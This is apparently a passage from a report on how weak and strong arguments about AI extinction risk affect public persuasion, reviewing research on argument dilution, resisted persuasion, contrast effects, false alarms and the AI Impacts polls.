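If inference is the only effect, a weak argument therefore does lasting harm only when people stop listening or fail to revise their beliefs. Either could be common, and even a fairly small share of listeners would matter. If a quarter of listeners stopped listening after the weak argument and the rest revised fully, average belief would end at about 0.48 instead of 0.60. If only one listener in eight kept the discount, the gap would be 3 percentage points, just large enough for the order experiment proposed earlier to detect.

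### Long lists of risks

An advocate who fears seeming to have only one weak point may offer ten points instead. But adding weak points to strong ones can make listeners judge the whole case less favourably, an effect psychologists call *argument dilution*. The usual explanation is that people average what they hear when they should add it up. Suppose someone rates four harms at 6 out of 7 for severity and two others at 2. The two milder harms raise the total severity but lower the average from 6 to 4.7.

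Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, looked for argument dilution in lists of side effects, using six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people heard a real radio-style commercial for an antidepressant, either complete or without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as slightly less severe overall, at 5.43 out of 7 compared with 5.62.

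Another experiment used an invented sleeping pill that could cause memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. Adding headache and dry mouth to the list lowered the pill's severity rating from 5.85 to 5.52. When the serious effects appeared in large red type, the rating returned to 5.84, even with the minor ones still listed. Across the experiments, dilution lowered perceived severity by about 0.29 standard deviations.

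Many lists of AI risks mix severe harms with minor ones. A campaigner might mention engineered pandemics and permanent loss of control, then add cheating on homework and annoying customer service bots. The last two are real, and much easier to prove than the first two. This report treats them as less severe claims, not weaker arguments. The drug experiments also mixed severe claims with minor ones, so they don't show how listeners respond to bad reasoning. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that adding minor side effects had no direct effect on how attractive people thought the antidepressant or the sleeping pill was, only an indirect one through severity ratings. A diluted list could make AI sound less dangerous without changing support for regulation.

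Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested arguments of varying perceived strength. In one of their four experiments, 123 young adults read a post promoting an annual health check. The strong argument was that the check could catch heart disease early. When this argument appeared alone, the average attitude was 3.56 out of 5. When three very weak arguments came before it, such as a free video and a break from the daily routine, the average fell to 3.11. When three moderately strong arguments came before it, the average rose to 4.07.

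Their other experiments mostly fit the same pattern. Three arguments about a smoother, quieter ride reduced support for a railway project that would save passengers half an hour. Mentioning better lighting and new windows increased support for renovating a cultural centre, apparently because people thought those were fairly good reasons. So an advocate can use several arguments but should leave out those listeners will find trivial. How well the ten AI Impacts arguments work together, for example, may depend on whether readers find the weakest of them moderate or silly.

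These "weak" arguments offered only small benefits, but none was fallacious, and Obermaier and Koch call for tests of arguments that are clearly specious. They also chose topics that participants had little stake in, and always put the weak arguments first. Order may not matter much, since Sivanathan and Kakkar found no significant difference between putting the minor side effects first and last, but they tested that on only about 200 people.

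Dilution doesn't always appear. The remark about James's punctuality raised his rating when it followed strong praise, although averaging would have lowered it. Students in that experiment rated him again after each remark, which may have encouraged them to count each one as a separate point in his favour. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* reports a preregistered experiment in which 796 people predicted students' grades. Irrelevant details, such as a student calling himself cheerful, did not make their predictions less extreme.

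The preprint *When Less is More*, which covers legal reasoning and arguments about AI regulation, is the closest test of this question. In its first study, adding a weak argument to a strong one seemed to make the strong one less persuasive, but the second study failed to replicate this. Advocates therefore have some reason to keep their lists of arguments short, but not to expect one weak argument to ruin a strong case.

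Long lists of arguments might even help with people who are barely paying attention. The textbook view is that such people count arguments more than they judge them. But according to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have hardly ever replicated the classic study behind this view. A Radboud project is repeating the study four times and is due to finish in 2029.

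### A tiny chance of a huge loss

Some advocates try to avoid the argument about likelihood. They say that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which would kill eight billion people, is an expected loss of 8,000 lives and would justify spending a lot on prevention. Counting everyone who might have been born later makes the number vastly larger.

Many people hear a trick in the argument that even a tiny chance of AI catastrophe is reason enough to act. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but he can always increase the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An argument that works equally well for any threat, however far-fetched, gives no reason to worry about AI in particular.

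The result also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, because the event has never happened. If the chance is one in a billion rather than one in a million, the expected loss falls from 8,000 lives to eight. A critic can use the same reasoning against delaying AI, by saying there is a tiny chance that delay will deprive us of the one invention that would have saved everybody from some other disaster.

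Listeners may also take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker has no stronger one, since someone who could defend a 10% chance of extinction would presumably say so. The phrase "even if it's one in a million" is meant as a concession for the sake of argument, but listeners can mistake it for the speaker's own estimate.

Most people who worry about AI don't think the chance is tiny, so they don't need this argument. Most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance, and even the listener who seriously doubted one of the six premises arrived at 7%. No one needs a philosophical argument to see that a bridge with a 7% chance of collapse should stay closed.

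This reply won't persuade someone who really thinks the chance is one in a million, because talking about the stakes gives them no reason to raise their estimate. Small probabilities also matter when an advocate asks people to act. A person who puts the risk at 26% may still doubt that a letter to a senator would change it by even a millionth, so deciding whether to write is much like deciding whether to vote.

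## How an earlier message changes the response to a later one

Someone who rejects a weak argument for AI risk may later hear a stronger one. Their response could depend on how confident they are in that rejection, how the two arguments compare, and whether the first speaker made a prediction that failed. Researchers have studied each of these factors, but rarely with AI as the topic.

### How sure people feel after saying no

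Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty argue in *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (2004) that an argument can have an effect even if it changes nobody's mind. They think people notice when they have resisted an argument, and feel surer of their own opinion if the argument seemed good. Resisting an argument that seemed bad gives them little reason to feel surer, because it might not have convinced anyone.

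The two psychologists had tested this in 2002 by telling undergraduates that their university might require them to pass an extra exam to graduate. Two groups read the same arguments for the exam, including that grades and starting salaries would go up. One group heard that these were the university's strongest arguments, while the other heard that they were weak and that the researchers wanted reactions to all kinds of points. Both groups wrote down counterarguments. A control group read an unrelated article.

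| | Unrelated article | Message with a "weak" label | Same message with a "strong" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: attitude to the exam | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Study 1: certainty | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Study 2: attitude to the exam | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Study 2: certainty | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Study 2: correlation between attitude and voting intention | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The groups didn't differ reliably in their attitudes. But students who thought they had resisted a strong message were more certain of their attitudes than the control group, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in the first study and 0.4 in the second. Their attitudes also better predicted how they intended to vote on the exam, accounting for about 79% of the variation, compared with 46% in the control group. In the first study, students who read the "weak" message seemed less certain than the control group,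 but that gap could be due to chance, and it almost vanished in the second study.

Another experiment in the series is close to the order experiment proposed earlier. About 15 minutes after the first message, the students read new arguments for the same exam. Those who had resisted a first message they believed was strong hardly changed their views. Those who had resisted one they believed was weak changed theirs about as much as the control group, who were reading a case for the exam for the first time, so the "weak" message had no measurable effect on how they responded to the second.

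This result gives advocates little reassurance. The researchers gave the students an innocent reason for the weak arguments, so the students could not infer, as people do from faint praise, that the university had nothing better. People who see a bad argument for AI risk online get no such explanation. Both groups also read the same text, so the experiment tested the effect of a reputation for weak arguments, not of bad reasoning itself. The students also could not skip the second message, as people online can.

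Later experiments by the same group found that resisting a message made people surer of their views only if they had thought hard about it and it came from an expert. The riskiest first message may therefore be a flawed argument with a big build-up. Suppose an advocate shares a two-minute clip of a famous scientist and calls it the best case for extinction risk. A sceptical engineer watches it closely, finds a missing step and decides that if this is the best case, he was right all along. If the advocate had called the clip a quick sketch, the engineer would have had less reason to feel surer. Nobody seems to have tested whether describing it that way would also make the clip less persuasive.

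Resisting an argument can also make people less sure of their attitudes, if they feel they resisted it badly. Tormala and Petty asked students how they felt about the exam and how certain they were, then gave them the message and had them type counterarguments. They told each student that a computer had compared these with other students' answers and rated them strong or weak, but the ratings were random. The students' attitudes didn't change. Those told that their counterarguments were weak became less certain, while the rest stayed at about 7 on a nine-point certainty scale.

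The researchers also asked how many phone calls each student would make to promote the exam. Attitudes correlated with the number of calls at 0.42 among students told that their counterarguments were strong, and at 0.16 among the others. The published statistics imply that only about 28 students received the discouraging feedback. If the other group was about the same size, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance. Later experiments gave the idea more support by finding that people who felt they had resisted badly were also easier to persuade afterwards.

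This could help advocates who have a good argument. A sceptic might respond to a careful case about AI training by saying that we can always unplug the machine, then find that he has no reply to the next question. He may keep his opinion but be less sure of it. A weak argument is unlikely to have this effect because it is easy to answer. Some evidence suggests that very strong arguments work even better on people who try to resist them. Tormala and Petty cite experiments in which people who tried and failed to resist a compelling message became surer of their new view than people who had changed their minds just as much without resisting.

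Being more certain of an opinion doesn't always make it harder to change. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. Many Americans fear AI but also want their country to build it faster than China does, and it isn't clear how greater certainty would affect such mixed opinions.

### When a poor first message helps, and when it hurts

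An argument can look better because a worse one came before it. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. The opposite is *assimilation*, in which people judge the second message to be more like the first than it is.

Tormala and Petty (2007), in *Contextual contrast and perceived knowledge*, asked 44 students at Ohio State University to read about two invented department stores. The description of the first store, Smith's, covered either one department or six. The description of the second, Brown's, covered three departments in detail and was the same for everyone. Students who had read the short description of Smith's rated Brown's 6.66 out of 9, and those who had read the long one rated it 5.47. Students who had read the short description also felt they knew more about Brown's, and this feeling statistically accounted for the difference in ratings.

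That is a big difference, but nobody in the experiment read about Brown's alone, so the short description may have helped Brown's or the long one may have hurt it. Students also tended to remember less about Brown's after the long description, so some of them may have been tired. The researchers had checked beforehand that each department's description was about equally convincing, so the short message contained less information but not weaker arguments.

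In later experiments the effect also appeared when the first message described a car or a person. Stanford GSB (2008) reports a related study in which students read a proposal for compulsory community service, supposedly by either a 14-year-old or a Princeton professor, and then the case for the extra exam, supposedly by an instructor at a local community college. They liked the exam proposal much more if they thought the first proposal was by the 14-year-old. Tormala suggested that advertisers could buy the slot before their own and fill it with a less compelling advert for something else.

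In a follow-up experiment, the contrast appeared only when the researchers had first prompted people to look for differences between things. When they had prompted people to look for similarities instead, the result reversed, and the professor's message helped the next one.

The reversal is probably the more important result for AI risk. The students read about two unrelated policies, which are easy to tell apart, but two arguments that AI could kill everyone share a topic and a conclusion, and the speakers often belong to the same movement. Listeners will tend to notice the similarities, so a silly first argument could make a good second one sound silly too.

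An advocate can point out how her argument differs from one her audience may have heard before. She might say, "You may have heard that AI will wake up and start hating us. I don't expect that. I'm worried about how companies train it." This should make contrast more likely, but nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment.

Assimilation may have the benefit of making some people read more carefully. In another experiment, people looking for similarities did so when the previous message, on a different issue, had come from someone untrustworthy. This happened mainly with people who don't usually enjoy thinking hard. If an untrustworthy speaker puts such people on their guard, their extra attention would make a well-reasoned argument for AI risk more persuasive and a slogan less so.

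In *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022) propose that people fit later information to their first impression whenever they can, and contrast the two only when the gap is too wide. They gave 206 people, mostly students, four arguments about abolishing cash. Some read one argument against the idea and then three in favour. Attitudes in this group averaged 4.43 out of 7 when the strongest of the three came straight after the opposing argument, and 3.83 when it came last, after milder ones.

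That fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The predicted pattern explained only about 2% of the variation in attitudes. When the sides were reversed, the order made almost no difference (4.02 and 4.14). People who read only favourable arguments averaged 4.29 or 4.46 depending on the order, so starting with an opposing argument had no clear benefit. The researchers also varied which side the first argument took, whereas the dispute about AI risk is about arguments of different quality on the same side.

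An older experiment described by Linne and colleagues varied the quality of the argument. People read a weak or a strong argument for an infrastructure project, then learned that its source had some experience in traffic planning. Those who had read the strong argument inferred more expertise from this than those who had read the weak one. If someone gives a bad argument for AI risk and then mentions six years in machine learning, listeners may no longer be impressed by that experience. Real experts may lose the most credibility, since listeners expect more of them and can judge a poor argument more harshly than if a layperson had made it.

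### False alarms

Weather forecasters have worried about crying wolf for decades. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area during the warning. Forecasters track this with the *false-alarm ratio*:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. However, they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes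 to avoid false alarms.

Casualty counts don't show how many people ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done, within a month of each event. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether they took protective action. It didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were, and people had very different ideas of what a false alarm is. It is hard to see how a county's record could affect the behaviour of people who don't know it. They may pick up a general attitude from neighbours and local television without counting false alarms, or the counties may differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

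In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys covering 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect either.

Laboratory experiments can control how often warnings are wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants became moderately less willing to follow the advice after false alarms. In a similar forecasting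 game, the cry-wolf effect was strongest for unqualified instructions to take precautions, because they conveyed a certainty that the forecaster didn't have. Instructions that included a probability did better.

Volcano researchers have reached a similar view. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* says that compliance falls most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction and nothing happens. Staying silent can reduce trust more than a false alarm does. Later reviewers thought the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean had been justified, even though the expected eruption didn't come. The failure to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia still draws criticism.

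False alarms can reduce people's response to later warnings, but usually by much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and in some studies not at all. These findings apply only loosely to AI risk. A tornado warning expires within hours and comes from the same agency each time, while warnings about AI come from hundreds of people who disagree with each other, and many have no date attached.

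A false alarm is also different from a weak argument. A careful forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster will usually see no disaster, and a careless one can be right by luck. How much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on the number. Suppose a listener thinks an advocate is equally likely to be a good forecaster or an alarmist whose disasters never happen. The advocate gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster by a certain date, and the date passes quietly. Then

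P(good forecaster | no disaster) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The advocate has lost almost nothing. If the advocate had said 90%, the same calculation would give 0.09. Someone who remembers only that the advocate warned of a disaster can't tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason to state the probability clearly and often.

### Have AI-risk advocates cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

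Guo's history is questionable. Some Victorian doctors feared that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents, but these were fears about local harm. An AI safety advocate who looked for claims that trains or electricity would wipe out humanity found none.

People have predicted the end of the world for other reasons, and it hasn't happened. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post for people who get into this argument, concedes that this record is some reason for doubt. One of its replies is that extinction can happen only once, so anyone alive to look back will find that every prediction of it failed, whether the risks were small or large. This is true and makes the record much less informative, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the next prediction.

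The post also suggests setting aside religious prophecy and looking only at warnings that many experts supported, such as those about nuclear war and the ozone layer. Most of these dangers were real, and people acted to prevent the worst. The list came from memory, so it isn't a reliable sample, but it shows that a successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing the date bug in old software before 2000, and when little went wrong at the new year, many people decided there had never been a problem.

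Critics' favourite example from AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company first released only a small version, then larger ones in stages until November. Many people now remember OpenAI saying that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, which sounds absurd because the model's text often became incoherent within a page.

But OpenAI was worried about misuse, such as people generating fake news articles, and wanted time to study it. It didn't predict that GPT-2 would escape human control or kill anyone. It may have been too cautious, but the harm it worried about was fairly mild, and it only called for delaying its own product. The retelling makes OpenAI's claim much more severe than it was.

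Other famous warnings have not been proven wrong either. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause gave no date for a catastrophe, and neither did the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that year or Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. That prediction cannot fail before 2043, and it was about the arrival of the technology, not a disaster.

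The advocate who checked the history of trains also asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since failed. Nobody produced one. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic followers, so there may be examples that nobody sent in. The replies did turn up some things that are harder to defend:

- In a 2023 report The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, and said that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above the lower limit.
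- One critic said that StopAI, a protest group, had once warned of sudden extinction from any model above 10²³ operations and later took the claim off its website. The advocate couldn't confirm this.

A third example came up in comments on the advocate's findings. One of the researchers who ran an experiment said the Twitter account AISafetyMemes had described it in a way that implied they had caught an AI trying to escape in the wild. Another commenter thought the post was a fair summary.

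Only the StopAI claim comes close to a false alarm, and even that was a claim about risk. The Future Society was proposing a rule. Proposing a rule doesn't mean predicting that every violation will cause harm, though a rule that looks silly still makes people take the next one less seriously. The AISafetyMemes post was an argument about present evidence, and it was criticized for omitting how the researchers had set up the experiment.

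Most of the serious warnings are conditional. They say the result could be catastrophic if companies build systems more capable than people and nobody has found a way to control them. Another chatbot that does no great harm doesn't test this. The warning would fail only if someone built such a system without solving the control problem and nothing terrible happened.

Critics can reasonably find this frustrating. Yudkowsky, for example, has refused to say when he expects disaster. If a warning can't be proved wrong for decades, its author can't use it to build a good record in the meantime. The advocate who had asked for failed predictions accepted this, and said people could fairly accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, by about 2035.

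So the charge is mostly wrong about what advocates predicted, but it could still affect how people respond to them. Someone who believes that OpenAI called GPT-2 a threat to humanity will judge the next warning as if OpenAI had really said that. Polls show little sign of such an effect so far. In the YouGov surveys described earlier, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives, although nobody knows what it would have been without the exaggerated posts.

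For a listener who hears a weak argument for AI risk and later a strong one, the mechanisms predict different things.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Predicted effect on the strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Greater certainty after resisting | She disagreed with the first argument, thought hard about it, and believed it was a strong case from an expert | Less persuasive |
| Resisting an argument that seems weak | She can see that it was weak, and doesn't take it for the best one available | Little or no change |
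| Lower certainty after resisting badly | She felt that her own counterarguments were poor, which is unlikely if the first argument was weak | More persuasive |
| Contrast | She notices how the two arguments differ | More persuasive |
| Assimilation | She sees them as the same kind of argument, or as coming from the same kind of person | Usually less persuasive, unless distrust makes her read more carefully |
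| False alarm | She remembers a prediction that seems to have failed, and connects it with the new speaker | Less persuasive, though field studies conflict |

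## Whether people can tell strong AI-risk arguments from weak ones

Many of the ways a weak argument could do harm require the listener to notice that it is weak. If she doesn't notice, it may persuade her. Several experiments suggest that people readily spot a trivial point but often miss a bad inference. The few studies that used arguments about AI are small, and their results are harder to interpret.

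### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known theory of when people notice the strength of an argument is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration means thinking a message through. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the *central route*, judging the claim by the arguments for it. Everybody else takes the *peripheral route* and goes by cues such as the speaker's credentials. Attitudes formed by the central route last longer and stand up better to counterarguments, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

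In a classic test, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recording that called for an extra exam before graduation (*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, 1981). Half heard that the exam might start the following year, and the other half that it might start in ten years, long after they had left.

The strong recordings used statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that already had the exam. The weak ones used opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers told some students that the recording came from a report by a high school class, and others that it came from a report by a commission under a Princeton professor.

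| | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Princeton professor | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Princeton professor | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

The scores measure support for the exam in units of roughly one standard deviation. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Their average support differed by 1.1 between strong and weak arguments, but by only 0.1 between sources. Among the other students, the difference was 0.3 for arguments and 0.7 for sources.

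A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. Students who heard the weak arguments from the high school class were less favourable than that, but with about 18 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

The arguments also changed how qualified students thought the speaker was. They rated his qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger gap than between the professor (6.8) and the class (5.7).

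A listener who expects dangerous AI within a few years is in roughly the same position as the students who faced the exam the next year, and has a motive to check the reasoning. One who expects it in a century may judge the argument by who signed the open letter. Ability also matters, because someone who doesn't know how companies train AI can care a great deal about the risk and still be unable to judge an argument about it.

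According to Simply Psychology, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's main prediction. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 13 comparisons of strong and weak arguments from Carpenter's data, covering 1,684 people. The average correlation between argument strength and persuasion was 0.19, equivalent to a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations. Argument strength had the sixth largest effect of the 30 message design choices they examined, which also included humour, metaphors and frightening language.

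Results vary widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.08 and 0.44, so the weak version will occasionally do as well as the strong one or better.

### Flaws that people miss

Even that modest result may overstate how well people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. Most of these researchers chose their strong and weak arguments by pretesting them, which makes the test nearly circular.

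Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, pointed out that an argument for a policy can be poor because the promised result is unlikely to follow or because it isn't worth having, and that the pretested arguments mix the two. When they had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in how desirable the results seemed but not in how likely they seemed.

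Dutch researchers checked whether those raters had missed faults in the arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) reports that two judges assessed 18 of the exam arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether anything else could explain the result. About 25% of the answers were unfavourable for the weak arguments, compared with 3% for the strong ones. The weak arguments did worse on likelihood as well as desirability, so the earlier raters had apparently overlooked faults in the reasoning.

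The researchers then wrote new texts for 60 students at the University of Nijmegen, keeping the promised benefits of an exam the same and weakening only the reasoning. In one text, average grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam. In the flawed version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The flawed version's only evidence that graduates earned more was one example from a hotel and catering school.

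The flaws made no measurable difference to attitudes, even among students who might have to take the exam. With only 15 students per version, however, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Better evidence comes from the 302 thoughts the students listed about the texts, two of which mentioned a flaw. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, reports a later experiment that varied likelihood and desirability separately. Texts with strong arguments for desirability were more persuasive.

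The public may have trouble telling good arguments for AI risk from bad ones. Extinction is equally undesirable in all of them, so a careful argument differs from a careless one in how well it shows that extinction could happen. The Nijmegen students missed that kind of difference. People may well notice that an annoying customer service bot is a trivial harm, the kind of example that weakens a case, but still not notice that "an AI escaped, so the machines will kill us all" skips most of the steps.

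### The AI Impacts polls

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the closest thing to a direct test with AI-risk arguments. They had written AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and wanted to know whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to persuade the public. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Some instead read a control text, which Grace and Young presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

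Before reading, participants' average estimate of p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Even the direction of this effect is uncertain, because a gap as big as 20% to 15% would occur about 7% of the time if the people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them.

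One of the arguments that did best was *human non-alignment*. According to this argument, people who broadly agree today about what a good outcome is may, "given much more power, choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic". AI may give some people or groups that power, and they could then bring about a future that is catastrophic by most other people's values.

One argument that did badly, called *large impacts*, has two steps. AI Impacts states the first as "AI development will have very large impacts, relative to the scale of human society." The second is that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Electricity also had very large impacts, but people don't expect it to cause human extinction.

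The other two top-ranked arguments were that AI could help people develop catastrophic weapons or other tools, and that events could move too fast for humans to control. Like human non-alignment, they concern familiar human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent agent with its own goals ranked lower. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

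The three arguments that Grace and Young considered worst all ranked in the bottom four of the ten. These were the arguments about large impacts, competition between AI developers or systems, and the fact that nobody understands how AI systems work inside. If the ranking were random, three arguments picked in advance would all land there about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that the public agreed with Grace and Young, two informed assessors, provided they formed their views before they saw the results.

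The fourth argument in that group, from expert opinion, came last overall. This struck Grace because advocates constantly cite experts in public. One reader of Grace's post suggested that it came last because the text told people that experts put the risk at around 5%. More than half the participants had started above that, so taking the experts seriously meant lowering their estimates. If so, the argument failed to raise p(doom) because people believed it. An expert with a much higher estimate might have raised theirs, but the poll didn't include one.

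### Compelling but irrelevant

The control text, a remark about songwriting, was the third least effective at raising p(doom), roughly as expected for a control. But it had the third highest rating for being compelling. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the ratings differed little between the arguments about human extinction and the control.

Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. Another reader pointed out that the text is a good argument that AI will help to make music, and participants may have rated it as that. If so, they were answering a slightly different question from the one Grace and Young meant to ask, and the poor match between ratings and estimates is weaker evidence of poor judgment. But that wouldn't explain why one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

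The way people entered their answers mattered as well. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range:

- Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice if you've forgotten the number.
- Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. The choices included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.
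- Button users also changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. That is odd, since a range such as 5–25% should hide small changes.

To calculate the average, Grace and Young converted each range to something like its geometric mean. For 5–25% that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, so a participant who thought 24% counted as 11%. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with errors of that size.

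Grace calls the poll small and scrappy and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The ranking of the arguments is especially uncertain. If the main round divided its 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text. Even if changes in p(doom) had a standard deviation of only 10 points, comparing groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of about 6 points or more between arguments. The arguments were also a few lines long and gave no concrete examples, so the results may show little about how people respond to a full case.

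### Objections without answers

In the first round, many participants called an argument fairly compelling but then lowered their estimate of the risk. Grace and Young eventually suspected that the cause was the counterarguments, which they had listed under each argument without any reply. When they left these out of the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall. Among the 40 people who had seen counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same.

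A split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But Grace and Young compared different rounds of the poll and didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so some other difference between the rounds could explain the split.

Research on *two-sided messages*, which mention the case against their own conclusion, supports the same conclusion. In 1999 O'Keefe pooled 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero, with a correlation of −0.002 in the reanalysis by O'Keefe and Hoeken. That average combines opposite effects. Two-sided messages that answer the objections they raise tend to be more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that leave the objections unanswered tend to be less persuasive.

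All the counterarguments in the poll were unanswered. A reader who sees an objection without a reply may conclude that the other side had none, much as the Cardiff students concluded that James's teacher had nothing good to say about his maths.

One commenter on the AI Impacts list found its objections consistently bad and supplied better ones. The list includes, for example, the objection to the catastrophic tools argument that having a dangerous technology doesn't make its use highly likely. If objections like this can outweigh the arguments they respond to, people may be no better at judging the case against AI risk than the case for it.

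Another commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk, but the general research gives some reason to expect it to work. Such a message closely resembles McGuire's refutational defence, so it might also help listeners resist the same objection when they hear it from a critic. It takes longer to say, though, and a speaker with thirty seconds may do better to leave out an objection than to raise it and run out of time to answer it.

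### AI experts and four readings

People who build AI systems for a living should have both the motivation and the ability to judge these arguments. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, after emailing 1,090. Each was randomly given one of four readings:

- An essay by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on why AI systems might end up with the wrong goals.
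- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mainly about other technologies.
- A vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as a baseline.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but both this change and the differences between the readings could be due to chance. The experts rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing.

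Field thinks that experts hold settled worldviews that a short reading doesn't change. That may be true, but the survey was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per group. With groups of that size, a survey can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which for the statement above is a full point on a five-point scale. Few five-minute readings change opinions that much. It is also unclear whether the 24 people who left were put off by the reading or just busy.

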